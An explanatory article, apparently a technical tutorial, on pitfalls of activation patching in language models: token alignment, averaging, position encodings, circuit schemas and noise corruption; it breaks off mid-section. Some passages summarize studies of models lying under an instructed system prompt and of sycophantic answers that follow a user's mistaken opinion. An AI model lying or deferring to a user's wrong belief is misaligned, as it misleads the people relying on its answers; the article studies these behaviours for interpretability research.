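# Pitfalls of activation patching between prompts that differ in length and wording

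## How activation patching is used to find where a correct answer is lost

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network an output depends on. A researcher runs a language model on one prompt, saves some of its activations (the numbers it computes along the way), and copies them into a second run on a different prompt. If the answer changes, the copied activations carried something the answer depends on. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a model does by breaking its computation into parts. It is also called causal tracing, causal mediation analysis or interchange intervention, as Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) note in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*.

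A model may answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. The weights are the same both times, so the difference must arise somewhere in the computation. Activation patching is an obvious tool for finding where the correct answer is lost, because it compares the two computations piece by piece. But it can also identify the wrong location, or none at all, for reasons that have more to do with the experiment than with the model.

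### What there is to patch

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The split varies by model. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), whose *PatchLens* lets non-specialists run patches in a browser. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it. The running vector at one token position is called the residual stream.

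Every layer contains attention heads and an MLP layer. An attention head moves information between positions: it weighs up the current position and all earlier ones, mixes what it finds there according to those weights, and adds the result to the current residual stream. It cannot read later positions. An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. In the notation of Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, leaving out some normalization steps, a layer computes:

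new residual stream = old residual stream + sum of the head outputs + MLP output

Because the heads' contributions are added together, a researcher can swap one head's contribution and leave the others unchanged. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and then into probabilities. The first token of the answer is predicted from the residual stream at the final token of the prompt, so an earlier sentence can affect that first token only through this one vector.

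### Three runs and a score

In an invented example, a model answers Canberra to the success prompt "What is the capital of Australia? Answer:". The failure prompt puts "I think it is Sydney." before the same words, and the model answers Sydney. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) built pairs like this from multiple-choice science questions in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when asked alone but wrongly when the prompt included a user's mistaken opinion.

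The experiment then needs three runs, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out as follows:

1. Run the model on the success prompt and save its activations. This is the source run.
2. Run the model on the failure prompt and record the output.
3. Run the failure prompt again, but overwrite one chosen activation with the saved copy and let the model recompute everything after it. This is the destination run.

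To score the result, take the logit for Canberra minus the logit for Sydney. Say this logit difference is +3 on the success prompt and -1 on the failure prompt, and that some patch brings the second number up to +1. The recovery is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

recovery = (patched - failure) / (success - failure) = (1 - (-1)) / (3 - (-1)) = 0.5

A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the logit difference. Values can fall outside that range, for instance when a patch pushes the model further towards Sydney. With these numbers, the two cities have equal logits at a recovery of 0.25, so the patch in the example reversed the model's preference while closing only half of the gap. A patch that disrupted the computation and left both cities with equal logits would also score 0.25, which is one reason the choice of metric matters.

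Researchers usually repeat the third run for every layer and token position, or for every attention head, and plot the recovery from each patch on a map. In the Canberra case, they must first decide which positions in the two prompts correspond, because the failure prompt is longer.

### The two directions

Denoising copies an activation from the success run into the failure run. It tests sufficiency, or whether that activation is enough to restore the correct answer. Noising copies an activation from the failure run into the success run. It tests necessity, or whether the correct answer survives without the original activation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that the two are not symmetric and shows why with a toy circuit in which two components, A and B, feed a third.

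If the third component needs both A and B, denoising A alone doesn't restore the answer, because B is still in its failing state. Noising either one breaks the answer, so noising finds both. If either one is enough for the third component, denoising either restores the answer, but noising one has no effect because the other still works. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss components that matter.

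Denoising can show high recovery at layer 20 even if the fault arose at layer 5, because a late activation from the source run contains the results of everything upstream of it. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps: an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Noising identifies the word embeddings, the head and the neuron, but denoising identifies only the neuron, because its saved activation already reflects the head's output.

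The labels also depend on which behaviour needs explaining. Sun and colleagues wanted to explain the wrong answer, so in part of their work they took activations from a run where the misleading keywords were masked and copied them into a run that contained the keywords, to test whether those activations were *necessary for the error*. Someone interested in the correct answer could just as accurately call the same patch a sufficiency test.

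Patching in either direction can only locate differences between the two runs, so it doesn't reveal computation that works the same way in both. For example, if the model looks up Australia's capital the same way with and without the opinion, no patch between the two prompts will show where the lookup happens.

### A well-mapped task: indirect object identification

Many experiments on activation patching itself use one sentence pattern and one small model, GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An example of the pattern is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next token is "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how the model completes these sentences and found 26 heads that are mainly responsible. Across 100,000 examples, the logit of the correct name was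 on average 3.56 higher than that of the wrong name, and it was higher in 99.3% of them.

The procedure Wang and colleagues describe is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that is left. At the second "John", duplicate token heads detect that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, where 7.3 means layer 7, head 3) carry that information to the final token and make later heads attend less to "John". Those later heads, the name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), attend to the remaining name and copy it towards the output. Two negative name mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging limits the loss when the model is wrong. Backup heads take over when a researcher disables the name movers.

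*Attribution Patching* (Nanda, 2023) gives a clear example of a patching map for this task. The comparison prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", and each patch copies the whole residual stream at one layer and position. In the early layers, only patches at the replaced name restore the answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the final token and stays there. Where the effect starts and ends was certain in advance, since the prompts differ only in that one name and the logits come from the final token. The map is informative because it shows that the transition is sharp and falls in the layers that contain the S-inhibition heads. Nanda adds that the map shows where the information about the second name is, but not what the model computes with it.

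Even on this task, patching one head at a time finds only part of the mechanism. Zhang and Nanda did this between natural prompts, scoring by logit difference, and detected three of the four S-inhibition heads and both negative name movers, but only one of the three name movers. Wang and colleagues had already found the heads this missed with path patching, a finer method that changes what one component passes to selected other components.

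Lessons from this task may not fully apply to the Canberra case. Given "Mary gave a drink to", the model correctly answers "John". This second prompt is a counterfactual prompt, meaning natural text that differs from the first in one chosen respect and has a different right answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues even require that the model answer both prompts correctly before patching. In the Canberra case, the right answer is the same for both prompts and the model gets one wrong, so patching has to locate an error and not just a changed fact.

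GPT-2 small sometimes fails at the names task too. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentions Mary again ("Mary had a good day") between the two clauses, the logit difference fell to 1.23 and the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases. An extra mention of John did not have this effect. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy on a different set of prompts.

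### What "where" can mean

If a patching map for the Canberra question shows one bright spot, that spot could mark where "Sydney" first passes from the opinion into the rest of the computation, where the model's choice changes from Canberra to Sydney, or where the model writes "Sydney" into the output after its choice is settled.

Sun and colleagues traced a case in which these places differ. They gave models four-option factual questions, preceded either by a neutral sentence or by a passage arguing for a wrong option. In Llama-3, the strongest single patch was at head 24 of layer 17. Copying that head's full output from the neutral run raised the probability of the correct option by about 47 percentage points on average. Copying only its attention pattern (which tokens it attends to and how strongly) still raised it by 42 points. So the head mostly copies whichever option it attends to,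 and the persuasive passage redirects its attention.

The redirection begins in shallower layers, where heads read the persuasive keywords and alter a single direction in the residual stream at the answer options. Head 24 then follows that direction. The model makes its choice at layer 17, but the misleading information enters earlier, so someone who wanted to block it before it spread would look at the shallower heads.

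### Two ways for a map to mislead

A result can be wrong about the model as well as ambiguous. The following hypothetical map shows recovery in the Canberra case when a researcher copies the residual stream at one layer and one position of a 12-layer model.

| After layer | "Australia" | "?" | "Answer" | ":" (final token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
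| 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

In this example, we stipulate that by layer 6, attention heads have copied "Sydney" to "Australia", "?" and "Answer". The final token reads from all three, and any one of them is enough to change the answer. Patching one position leaves two copies of "Sydney" in place, so the early cells stay near zero, whereas patching all three together at layer 6 would give 0.9. The 1.0 in the bottom corner doesn't show where the answer is lost, because a patch there copies the finished answer. A reader who saw only the single-position results would naturally conclude that the answer is lost at the final token, between layers 6 and 8. This would be a false localization, which is a result that places the loss in a few components or positions when it does not happen there, or not only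 there.

The opposite error is to find the loss spread over many components, or in none, when a few are responsible. In this second imaginary map, the researcher copies only the combined output of one layer's attention heads at one position.

| Layer | "Australia" | "?" | "Answer" | ":" (final token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
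| 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Suppose that only two heads, one in layer 6 and one in layer 10, write "Sydney" at the final token, and that either can do it alone. Restoring one leaves the other active, so no layer appears to matter much, although restoring both would give 0.9. Noising would reveal both heads, because copying either one from the failure run into the success run is enough to produce the wrong answer. The same check would have revealed the three copies behind the first map.

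In a real model, we can't set in advance where the correct answer is lost, so a patching map where no layer stands out is hard to interpret. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) patched LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B one layer at a time and found no band of layers that consistently restored the correct token. Marín concludes that this result is consistent with either a mechanism distributed over many layers or a localized one that single-layer patching fails to detect.

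## Matching tokens when two prompts have different lengths

A token alignment is a rule for matching positions in the source run to positions in the destination run. If two prompts differ by one word, and that word is a single token in both, each position matches the one with the same index, but the Canberra prompts need a less obvious rule.

### Copying by index

If we count each word and punctuation mark as one token, "What is the capital of Australia? Answer:" has 9 tokens. Putting "I think it is Sydney." in front adds 6, so the failure prompt has 15. The table shows two ways to choose a source for each of the 15 tokens.

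| Index | Failure prompt | Success token at the same index | Success token with the same role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | What | none |
| 2 | think | is | none |
| 3 | it | the | none |
| 4 | is | capital | none |
| 5 | Sydney | of | none |
| 6 | . | Australia | none |
| 7 | What | ? | What |
| 8 | is | Answer | is |
| 9 | the | : | the |
| 10 | capital | none | capital |
| 11 | of | none | of |
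| 12 | Australia | none | Australia |
| 13 | ? | none | ? |
| 14 | Answer | none | Answer |
| 15 | : (final token) | none | : |

Copying by raw index overwrites the state of "Sydney" with the state of "of". If a researcher does this before the first layer, when the opinion has not yet affected any other token, the rest of the model never receives "Sydney". If the answer returns to Canberra, it does so because the patch deleted the opinion, and the state of "of" contributed nothing. But a map labelled with the tokens of the success prompt shows the recovery at "of", as if the model stored its knowledge of Australia's capital at a preposition.

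Labelling the same cell "Sydney" would describe its location better, but it would still be wrong to say that the success run supplied the missing answer. One control is to overwrite the state at "Sydney" with the state of a word from an unrelated prompt. If the answer "Canberra" returns just as often, the content of the patch didn't matter.

Raw indexing also leaves the last six tokens without a source. One of them is the final token, where any effect in the last layers has to appear. The success run's final state, which contains the finished answer, goes to "the" at index 9, where nothing reads it after the last layer. The map would show no effect in the later layers, and a researcher could mistake this for a loss spread too thinly to see.

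Matching by role shifts every source by six positions, so the activation at "Australia" is patched into "Australia" and the final token has a counterpart, but the opinion tokens still have none. An error that enters at "Sydney" can therefore show up only later, at whichever question token has received information from the opinion. To patch the opinion, the researcher needs a success prompt with six tokens in the same place, such as "I think it is raining." This changes the comparison and may change the result.

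### Averaging over many pairs

Most published maps are averages over many pairs. These averages can be wrong when the pairs differ from one another, even if the two prompts within each pair have the same length. In this invented example, each success prompt has "Canberra" where the failure prompt has "Sydney". Patching the name gives a recovery of 0.8 in every pair, and patching anything else does nothing.

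| Opinion before the question | Index of the name | Position counted from the end |
|---|---|---|
| I think it is Sydney. | 5 | 11 |
| My guess is Sydney. | 4 | 11 |
| Someone told me that it is Sydney. | 7 | 11 |
| Sydney, I think. | 1 | 14 |

Averaging by index gives 0.2 at each of four positions, so one strong site looks like four weak ones. With more varied opinions, the effect could be too small to distinguish from noise. Counting from the end is better, giving 0.6 at one position and 0.2 at another. Only averaging by role gives the true value of 0.8. Plotting a few pairs separately would reveal the problem, because each plot would have one bright cell in a different column.

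### What else changes with length

Tokenizers don't always use one token per word, and different tokenizers can split the same text differently. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) used prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a later year. GPT-2 small splits the first year into "17" and "41" and solves the task. Llama-3-8B splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, and its accuracy on the same prompts was 0%, presumably because one two-digit token never followed another in its training data. A table of corresponding positions made for one model may therefore be useless for another.

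Chat models add tokens that the user never typed. Markers open and close each turn, there may be a system prompt, and the final token is the end of the marker that opens the model's reply instead of ":". Important computation can happen at these added tokens. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) studies how a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model chooses between sooner and later rewards. Four tokens separate the user's text from the reply: an end marker, a line break, a start marker and the word "assistant". At the end marker, the states that lead to a short-term choice overlap heavily with those that lead to a long-term one, but by "assistant" the two groups are cleanly separate. If the alignment is off by two or three tokens here, patching would copy a state from before the choice over a state from after it.

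Position itself is another complication. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each index to the token's embedding:

initial residual stream at index i = embedding of the token + vector for index i

If a researcher copies the activation at "Australia" from index 6 to index 12, it still contains the position vector for index 6. A head at "?" that finds the preceding token by looking for index 12 may then miss it. The patched activation is off-distribution, meaning that ordinary prompts of this kind do not produce it. The patch can therefore fail even when the tokens are correctly matched by role, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that "Australia" doesn't matter. To check for this, the researcher can put six neutral tokens in front of a prompt and patch between the two versions. If both versions give the same answer without patching but the patch breaks it, the shift in position is a likely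 cause.

Llama, Qwen and many other recent models use rotary position encodings, which add nothing to the residual stream. An attention head compares a query (what the current position is looking for) with a key (what an earlier position offers). Rotary encoding turns both vectors by an angle that grows with their index, so that the score depends only on the distance between them:

score(i, j) = (Rᵢqᵢ) · (Rⱼkⱼ) = qᵢ · Rⱼ₋ᵢkⱼ

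Here q is the query, k is the key and R is the rotation for the index beside it. Patching the residual stream doesn't cause a position mismatch, because the destination run computes a new query and key from the copied state and rotates them for their new position. But a key saved *after* rotation keeps the rotation for its old index. "Australia" is three tokens before the final token in both prompts, but if its rotated key comes from index 6 and the query is at index 15, the head scores it as if it were nine tokens back. Values and head outputs aren't rotated, so this problem doesn't affect them.

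Attention patterns are harder to copy. At the final token, a head has 9 attention weights in the success run and 15 in the failure run. Setting the weights on the six extra tokens to zero would stop the head from attending to the opinion, and that alone could restore the answer "Canberra".

In many models, the first token has an unusually large state, and attention heads with nothing relevant to read put most of their attention on it. If the tokenizer adds no start marker, "What" is the first token of the success prompt but the seventh of the failure prompt. Matching tokens by role would then copy the state of a first token into the middle of the failure prompt.

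### Counting from the end

*Localizing Lying in Llama*, an early study by Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), avoided most of these problems by working backwards from the end of the prompt. The study asked LLaMA-2-70b-chat whether simple statements were true, using one system prompt that told the model to be helpful and honest and another that told it to give wrong answers. The system prompts differ in length and wording, but the text after them is the same: the question, the statement, and the opening words of a reply, such as "The statement is definitely". The model only had to add "True" or "False".

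Campbell and colleagues copied the outputs of attention heads from the honest run into the lying run at the last 25 positions, five layers at a time. Because both prompts end in the same text, this pairs identical tokens. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised the lying run's accuracy from 2% to 63%. They then left out one head at a time and found 46 heads whose absence made the patch less effective. Patching only those 46 gave 83% accuracy on statements about science, compared with 64% for all the heads in the five layers. Copying the outputs of the same 46 heads from the lying run into the honest run lowered the honest run's accuracy from 96.2% to 19.5%.

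The window of 25 positions doesn't reach back to the system prompts, so the experiment could not show where the instruction to lie first affects the question. It also could not show which of the 25 positions matter, because the patch covers all of them at once. The choice of layers has better support from separate evidence that requires only the last token of the two prompts to match. Campbell and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations. In the early and middle layers, many probes trained under one system prompt also worked under the other, with accuracy of up to 90%. After about layer 23, the accuracy of many fell as low as 10%, which suggests that the model had reversed its representation of truth.

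Counting from the end works only if the prompts differ at the beginning. Suppose the opinion comes after the question: "What is the capital of Australia? I think it is Sydney. Answer:". The fourth token from the end is now "Sydney" in the failure prompt and "Australia" in the success prompt. The patch would overwrite "Sydney" with "Australia" and delete the opinion again, but this time the result would look plausible. Patching only the final token avoids having to match any other tokens, but it has its own pitfalls.

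### What summing over positions hides

Some methods sidestep alignment by ignoring positions altogether. This is common in automatic circuit discovery, which looks for the smallest part of a model's computation that performs a task. Such a circuit consists of components and edges, where an edge is a connection from one component's output to another's input. Patching every edge separately would take too long, so researchers often use a gradient to estimate what each patch would do:

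estimated effect ≈ (output in the other run - original output) · gradient of the score at the receiving component's input

The gradient measures how quickly the score changes with that input, so the product is a straight-line estimate of the patch's effect. Automatic methods have commonly summed these estimates over all positions before ranking the edges.

Haklay and colleagues point out two errors that summing an edge's effects across positions can cause. The first is cancellation. If an edge raises the score by 3 at "Australia" and lowers it by 3 at the final token, its total is zero, and an important edge is left out of the circuit. The second is overestimation. An edge with an effect of 0.3 at each of 15 positions has a total of 4.5, so it ranks above an edge with an effect of 4 at a single position. This favours edges with weak effects at many positions and makes the mechanism look more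 diffuse than it is.

Cancellation and overestimation were both common on the names task in GPT-2 small. To measure cancellation, Haklay and colleagues ranked edges once by the sum of their absolute effects and once after adding up signed effects over positions. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% between rankings made by one method from different subsets of the data. To measure overestimation, they compared the ranking by summed absolute effects with a ranking by each edge's largest effect at any one position. These differed by 17.5%, compared with 3.6% for the control. For the top 10% of edges, both differences were about 12%. So a ranking that ignores positions gets most of the important edges right, but about one in six of its top 1% are wrong.

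Their alternative scores every edge separately at every position, including edges between positions, which only attention heads create. A head at the final token depends on "Australia" through its own query and the key and value at "Australia". For each of these vectors, the method swaps in the version from the other run, recomputes the head's output and multiplies the change by the gradient. It then builds the circuit backwards from the logits at the final token. At each step, it considers the edges that lead into a component already in the circuit and adds the one with the largest absolute effect. Finally, it removes anything with no path from the input.

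On the task about years, where all prompts have the same number of tokens, the position-aware circuits matched the model about as well as the position-blind ones, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction comes from how the circuits are defined, because a position-blind circuit that needs an edge at one token has to include that edge at every token.

### Spans in place of positions

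For prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues introduce schemas. A schema divides every prompt into the same sequence of labelled spans, and each span can contain any number of consecutive tokens. For example, "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another would both fill the span "subject". A schema for the Canberra case might have the spans "opinion", "question words", "country", "question mark", "answer label" and "final token". The method then takes four steps:

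1. Score every edge on the actual tokens of each prompt.
2. Add up the scores of all edges that run between the same two spans, and average the sums over the prompts.
3. Build a circuit from these averages, treating each span as one position.
4. To test the circuit on a prompt, turn each span-level edge back into all the token-level edges it stands for and disable the rest.

Giving the name its own span in the schema would fix the smeared average above, because every "Sydney" would then go into that span. But the second step still adds signed scores, so effects can cancel within a span, and a long span can get a high score from many small effects. A single "opinion" span would bring back a little of the problem that schemas are meant to solve.

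Writing schemas by hand is slow, so Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write them. They gave Claude three groups of five prompts, and it wrote a schema for each group and merged the three into one. It then tried to apply the merged schema to the sampled prompts, and started again if it failed on 20% or more of them. In a second version, they also gave Claude a mask marking the tokens that most influenced the target model's output, as measured by a gradient, and told it to give those tokens their own spans.

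An application counted as valid if the spans were in the right order and every token belonged to exactly one span. In the runs used for the main results, which were the best of three, 92.4% to 100% of applications were valid, and a human annotator agreed with 81.5% to 100% of the span labels. In one of the other runs, only 48.1% of applications were valid. The researchers removed the invalid applications but kept those that were valid but wrong, since no automatic test can find them.

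They judged circuits by how often the circuit's top answer matched the full model's. On all three of their tasks, schema-based circuits reached high agreement at much smaller sizes than circuits that ignored positions. Schemas made with the mask did about as well as human ones. On the task about years, the schema made without the mask put all four digits of the first year into one span, whereas the human and masked schemas separated the first two digits from the last two. Its small circuits agreed with the model less often, although its larger ones did better. The choice of span boundaries can therefore affect how localized a mechanism appears.

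The third task comes closest to a case where the model loses the correct answer. It uses sentences such as "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them" and asks whom "she" refers to. Llama-3-8B gave the stereotyped answer (the nurse, in this example) in 64.8% of cases, and Haklay and colleagues looked for circuits only in those cases. Small circuits often gave the correct answer, but larger ones shifted to the stereotyped answer. Separating positions made this pattern clearer. Haklay and colleagues suggest that some components support both answers. If so, a circuit that restores the correct answer need not contain the place where the full model loses it.

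Schemas require the spans to come in the same order in every prompt. Even the names task needed two separate datasets, because "Mary and John" and "John and Mary" put the two roles in opposite orders. An opinion before the question and an opinion after it would likewise need separate maps. Schemas also solve only the averaging problem. The Canberra success prompt can have an empty "opinion" span, but that span has no state to copy into "Sydney".

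### Fixed templates and interpolated anchors

Some researchers choose their model or prompts so that lengths vary less. Rios-Sialer and colleagues picked Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 partly because it answers without first writing out its reasoning. Such reasoning would shift the position of everything after it, whereas a fixed template lets them align the two runs. The template guarantees a match only for its own tokens, not for text of varying length inside it. Their results are also limited to a model that answers immediately, and they list models that reason first as future work.

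Where the wording itself differs, a researcher can use anchors and linear interpolation. Anchors are tokens that clearly correspond, and the tokens between two anchors get a source in proportion to how far along they are. Take the rewording "What is the name of the capital city of Australia?" with "What" and "Australia" as anchors. They are at indices 1 and 10 here, and at 1 and 6 in the original, so for a token at index p:

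source index = 1 + (p - 1) × 5/9, rounded to the nearest whole number

"Capital", at index 7, correctly receives the state of "capital", but so does "the" just before it, and "city" receives the state of "of". If the patch at "the" restores the answer, the map will show the effect at "the", even though the patched state came from "capital". Interpolation assigns every token a source, so the map has no gaps to show that some pairs are meaningless.

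Interpolation is even less suitable for inserted text. Suppose the anchors around the opinion are a start marker, at index 0 in both prompts, and "What", at index 1 in the success prompt and index 7 in the failure prompt. "Sydney", at index 5 in the failure prompt, then gets a source index of 5/7, which rounds to 1, so the patch overwrites its activation with the one from "What". The opinion disappears again. It would help to mark the interpolated cells on the map and to check whether the conclusion holds for the anchors alone.

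### Matching the words that changed

If two prompts differ only in certain names or terms, one can match those and leave the rest of the prompt alone. Abo Mokh, Lynn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems*, with school mathematics problems in Modern Standard Arabic and five dialects. Each problem has a direct translation and a localized version, so that, for instance, Lloyd in Toulouse, paid in dollars, becomes Metwally in Cairo, paid in pounds. The right answer stays the same, but in 316 of 3,582 pairs, Gemma 4 models solved one version and failed the other.

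To patch between such versions, Abo Mokh and colleagues found the stretches where the two texts differ and paired them in order of appearance. They then copied the residual stream token by token. If one name had more tokens than the other, they copied only as many tokens as the shorter name had, starting from the first.

At the best layer, patching the matched words led to a correct answer in 54.7% of cases, compared with 35.7% for an unrelated span of the same length, so the location does seem to matter. But copying states from the changed words of a *different* problem gave 52.3%. Abo Mokh and colleagues therefore leave open whether the patch transfers a particular name, some general feature of translated or localized text, or something broader. The 52.3% result suggests that most of the effect came from replacing the original words, and little from the exact words that took their place.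 The raw-index patch in the Canberra case needed the same control, with states copied from a different problem.

Copying from the front may also have weakened the matched patch. Only the last token of a name has access to the whole name. If the source name has four tokens and the destination name has two, the state that could represent the full source name is not copied.

*What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the last token matters, from a study of how models infer a drug's purpose from endings such as "-cillin". In Meditron3, a medical model, patching the last token of the name raised the probability of the expected answer by up to 17.6 percentage points, compared with 8.6 for the second-to-last token and 0.4 for the first. This is partly because the informative part of these names is at the end, so the difference between tokens may be smaller for names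 of people and cities. It would still be sensible to try aligning names by their last tokens, and to report pairs with equal and unequal token counts separately.

### Discarding pairs of unequal length

The strictest solution is to patch only between prompts with the same number of tokens. Every position then has a counterpart, and the position encodings match. However, the remaining pairs may not be typical.

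Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, damaged prompts by deleting words, replacing them with words like "the" and "of", scrambling their spelling, or inserting irrelevant sentences. They left deletions and insertions out of their patching experiments with pretrained models because these change the prompt's length. For replacement and scrambling, they excluded any pair whose token counts differed. They don't say how many pairs this removed, and they list replacement among the changes that alter the token count in one passage but say it preserves length in another.

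The prompt pairs that still have equal token counts are probably the ones with milder changes. Replacing a three-token word with "the" shortens the prompt, and scrambling a common word usually splits it into more tokens. The more words a researcher changes, the less likely the token count is to stay the same.

In the pairs that remained, patching damaged positions had the larger effect in early layers, and patching undamaged positions had the larger effect in later ones. Garg and Beck found the same order in a small model that they trained on number sequences, where every number is one token, so they didn't have to drop any pairs. This makes it less likely that the filter caused the pattern. Their result doesn't show what happens when one prompt has an inserted sentence, such as the opinion about Sydney.

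Mo and colleagues applied a stricter filter. They made four versions of each drug name by keeping or replacing its stem and its ending. For example, ampicillin became dimicillin or the meaningless dimiglimto. For patching, they kept only sets in which all four names had the same number of tokens and all four full prompts did too. They also required the model to give the expected answer a probability at least 0.1 higher for the real name than for the meaningless one. They started with 653 drugs, each with a different ending, and were left with 168 sets covering 56 of those endings, or about 9%. There is no separate figure for how many sets the length filter removed.

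A filter like this could favour rare drugs. Tokenizers tend to split invented names into several pieces, so a real name is more likely to match if it is unusual enough to be split too. Mo and colleagues found that OLMo-3-7B relied more on a name's ending when the drug appeared less often in its training data, at least on multiple-choice questions (correlation -0.21). The patched sample might therefore exaggerate how much models depend on endings. But Mo and colleagues found no significant link between this dependence and two measures of how the tokenizer splits a name, which makes a strong bias less likely.

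Adding noise to the original prompt keeps the lengths equal without discarding any pairs, but the experiment then compares the prompt with a noisy copy of itself rather than with a different prompt. Researchers who do discard pairs can check for bias by comparing the kept and discarded pairs on accuracy, logit difference and word frequency, none of which requires aligned tokens. If the two groups differ, the patching results describe only the pairs whose lengths matched.

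## Corrupting a fact with random noise or with a different subject

Adding noise avoids the alignment problem because it needs no second prompt. The model runs once on the original text, then again on the same text with random numbers added to the embeddings (the initial vectors) of a few key tokens. If the noise is strong enough, the model stops giving the right answer, and the noised run replaces the run on the failure prompt.

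This method is called Gaussian noise corruption because the random numbers come from a normal (Gaussian) distribution. A noised embedding is unlike that of any word in the model's training data, and experiments often find that corrupting with noise and corrupting with real words produce different patching maps.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, under the name causal tracing. They wanted to know where GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, recalls facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They collected 1,000 prompts that the model completed correctly and added noise to every token of the subject's name:

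noised embedding = embedding + ε, where each entry of ε has mean 0 and standard deviation 3σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. The experiment used ten random draws of noise per prompt. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%.

Restoring the residual stream at a single layer and position worked best at the prompt's final token in the last layers, as expected, and at the subject's last token, where restoring one vector at layer 15 closed 8.7 points of the 18.6-point gap. Meng and colleagues also restored MLP and attention outputs separately, ten consecutive layers at a time because single layers had almost no effect. At the subject's last token, the best window of MLP layers, centred on layer 17, raised the probability to 15.0%, while attention windows added only 1.6 points. Meng and colleagues concluded that the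 middle MLP layers retrieve the fact at the subject's last token, and that attention later copies it to the end of the prompt.

The last subject token wasn't decisive for every subject. The decisive token was "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric and "Windows" for the maker of Windows Media Player. Averaging by last subject token therefore makes the effects on the map look weaker, much as averaging by index did in the Sydney example. When Meng and colleagues picked the best MLP window separately for each prompt, the probability averaged 23.6%, although part of that increase comes from selecting cells that were high by chance.

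Three variations on the corruption produced much the same maps: noising the token after the subject as well, matching the noise to the mean and covariance of real embeddings, and drawing the noise from a uniform distribution. But all three still use noise, so their agreement doesn't show what would happen with a real alternative subject.

### The same kind of facts with a swapped subject

Zhang and Nanda compared the two kinds of corruption in GPT-2 XL. They built 145 pairs of prompts with equal token counts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". For the swap, they copied activations from one prompt in each pair into the other, then did the reverse. For the noise, they kept the text the same and added noise to the subject as Meng and colleagues had. In both cases they restored five adjacent MLP layers at the subject's last token.

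The map had a clear peak near layer 16 under noise, but the peak was barely visible when the subject was swapped for a different one. The noise peak was two to five times as high across window sizes, and the contrast appeared with both probability and logit difference as the metric.

The two corruptions remove different information. Noise obscures everything about the Eiffel Tower, including that it is a landmark, while the swap changes only which landmark it is. The peak in the noise map could therefore include general processing that the swap leaves intact. This makes it unsafe to conclude from the noise map alone that recall happens in a narrow band of MLP layers, or from the swap map alone that it is diffuse.

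Swapping the subject also introduces a competing answer. After five MLP layers have received the Eiffel Tower's activations, the rest of the model is still processing Kinkakuji and still supports "Kyoto". A noised run usually has no such specific alternative. Either difference could shrink the swap peak even if the noise peak is real. To test the first difference, one could swap in a subject of a different kind, such as a person, and see whether the peak grows.

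Zhang and Nanda say they do not consider the noise results illusory or overly inflated. They also found cases where the swap gave a sharper peak than noise. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they corrupted the numbers in simple arithmetic problems, either with noise or by replacing them with other numbers. Replacement concentrated the effect up to four times as strongly as noise for addition and subtraction, but the two methods nearly agreed for multiplication.

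On the task about years, earlier work had identified four attention heads in GPT-2 small that matter. Zhang and Nanda found the same four when they replaced the last two digits of the first year with "01". When they added noise to those digits instead, with logit difference as the metric, they found only two of the four and flagged six other heads. So noise can make a mechanism look more localized on one task and more diffuse on another, and nobody has a rule for predicting which.

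### Evidence that noise disrupts the mechanism

Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise does more than remove information. They looked for signs of this in the names task by corrupting only the second "John", either with noise or by replacing it with "Mary".

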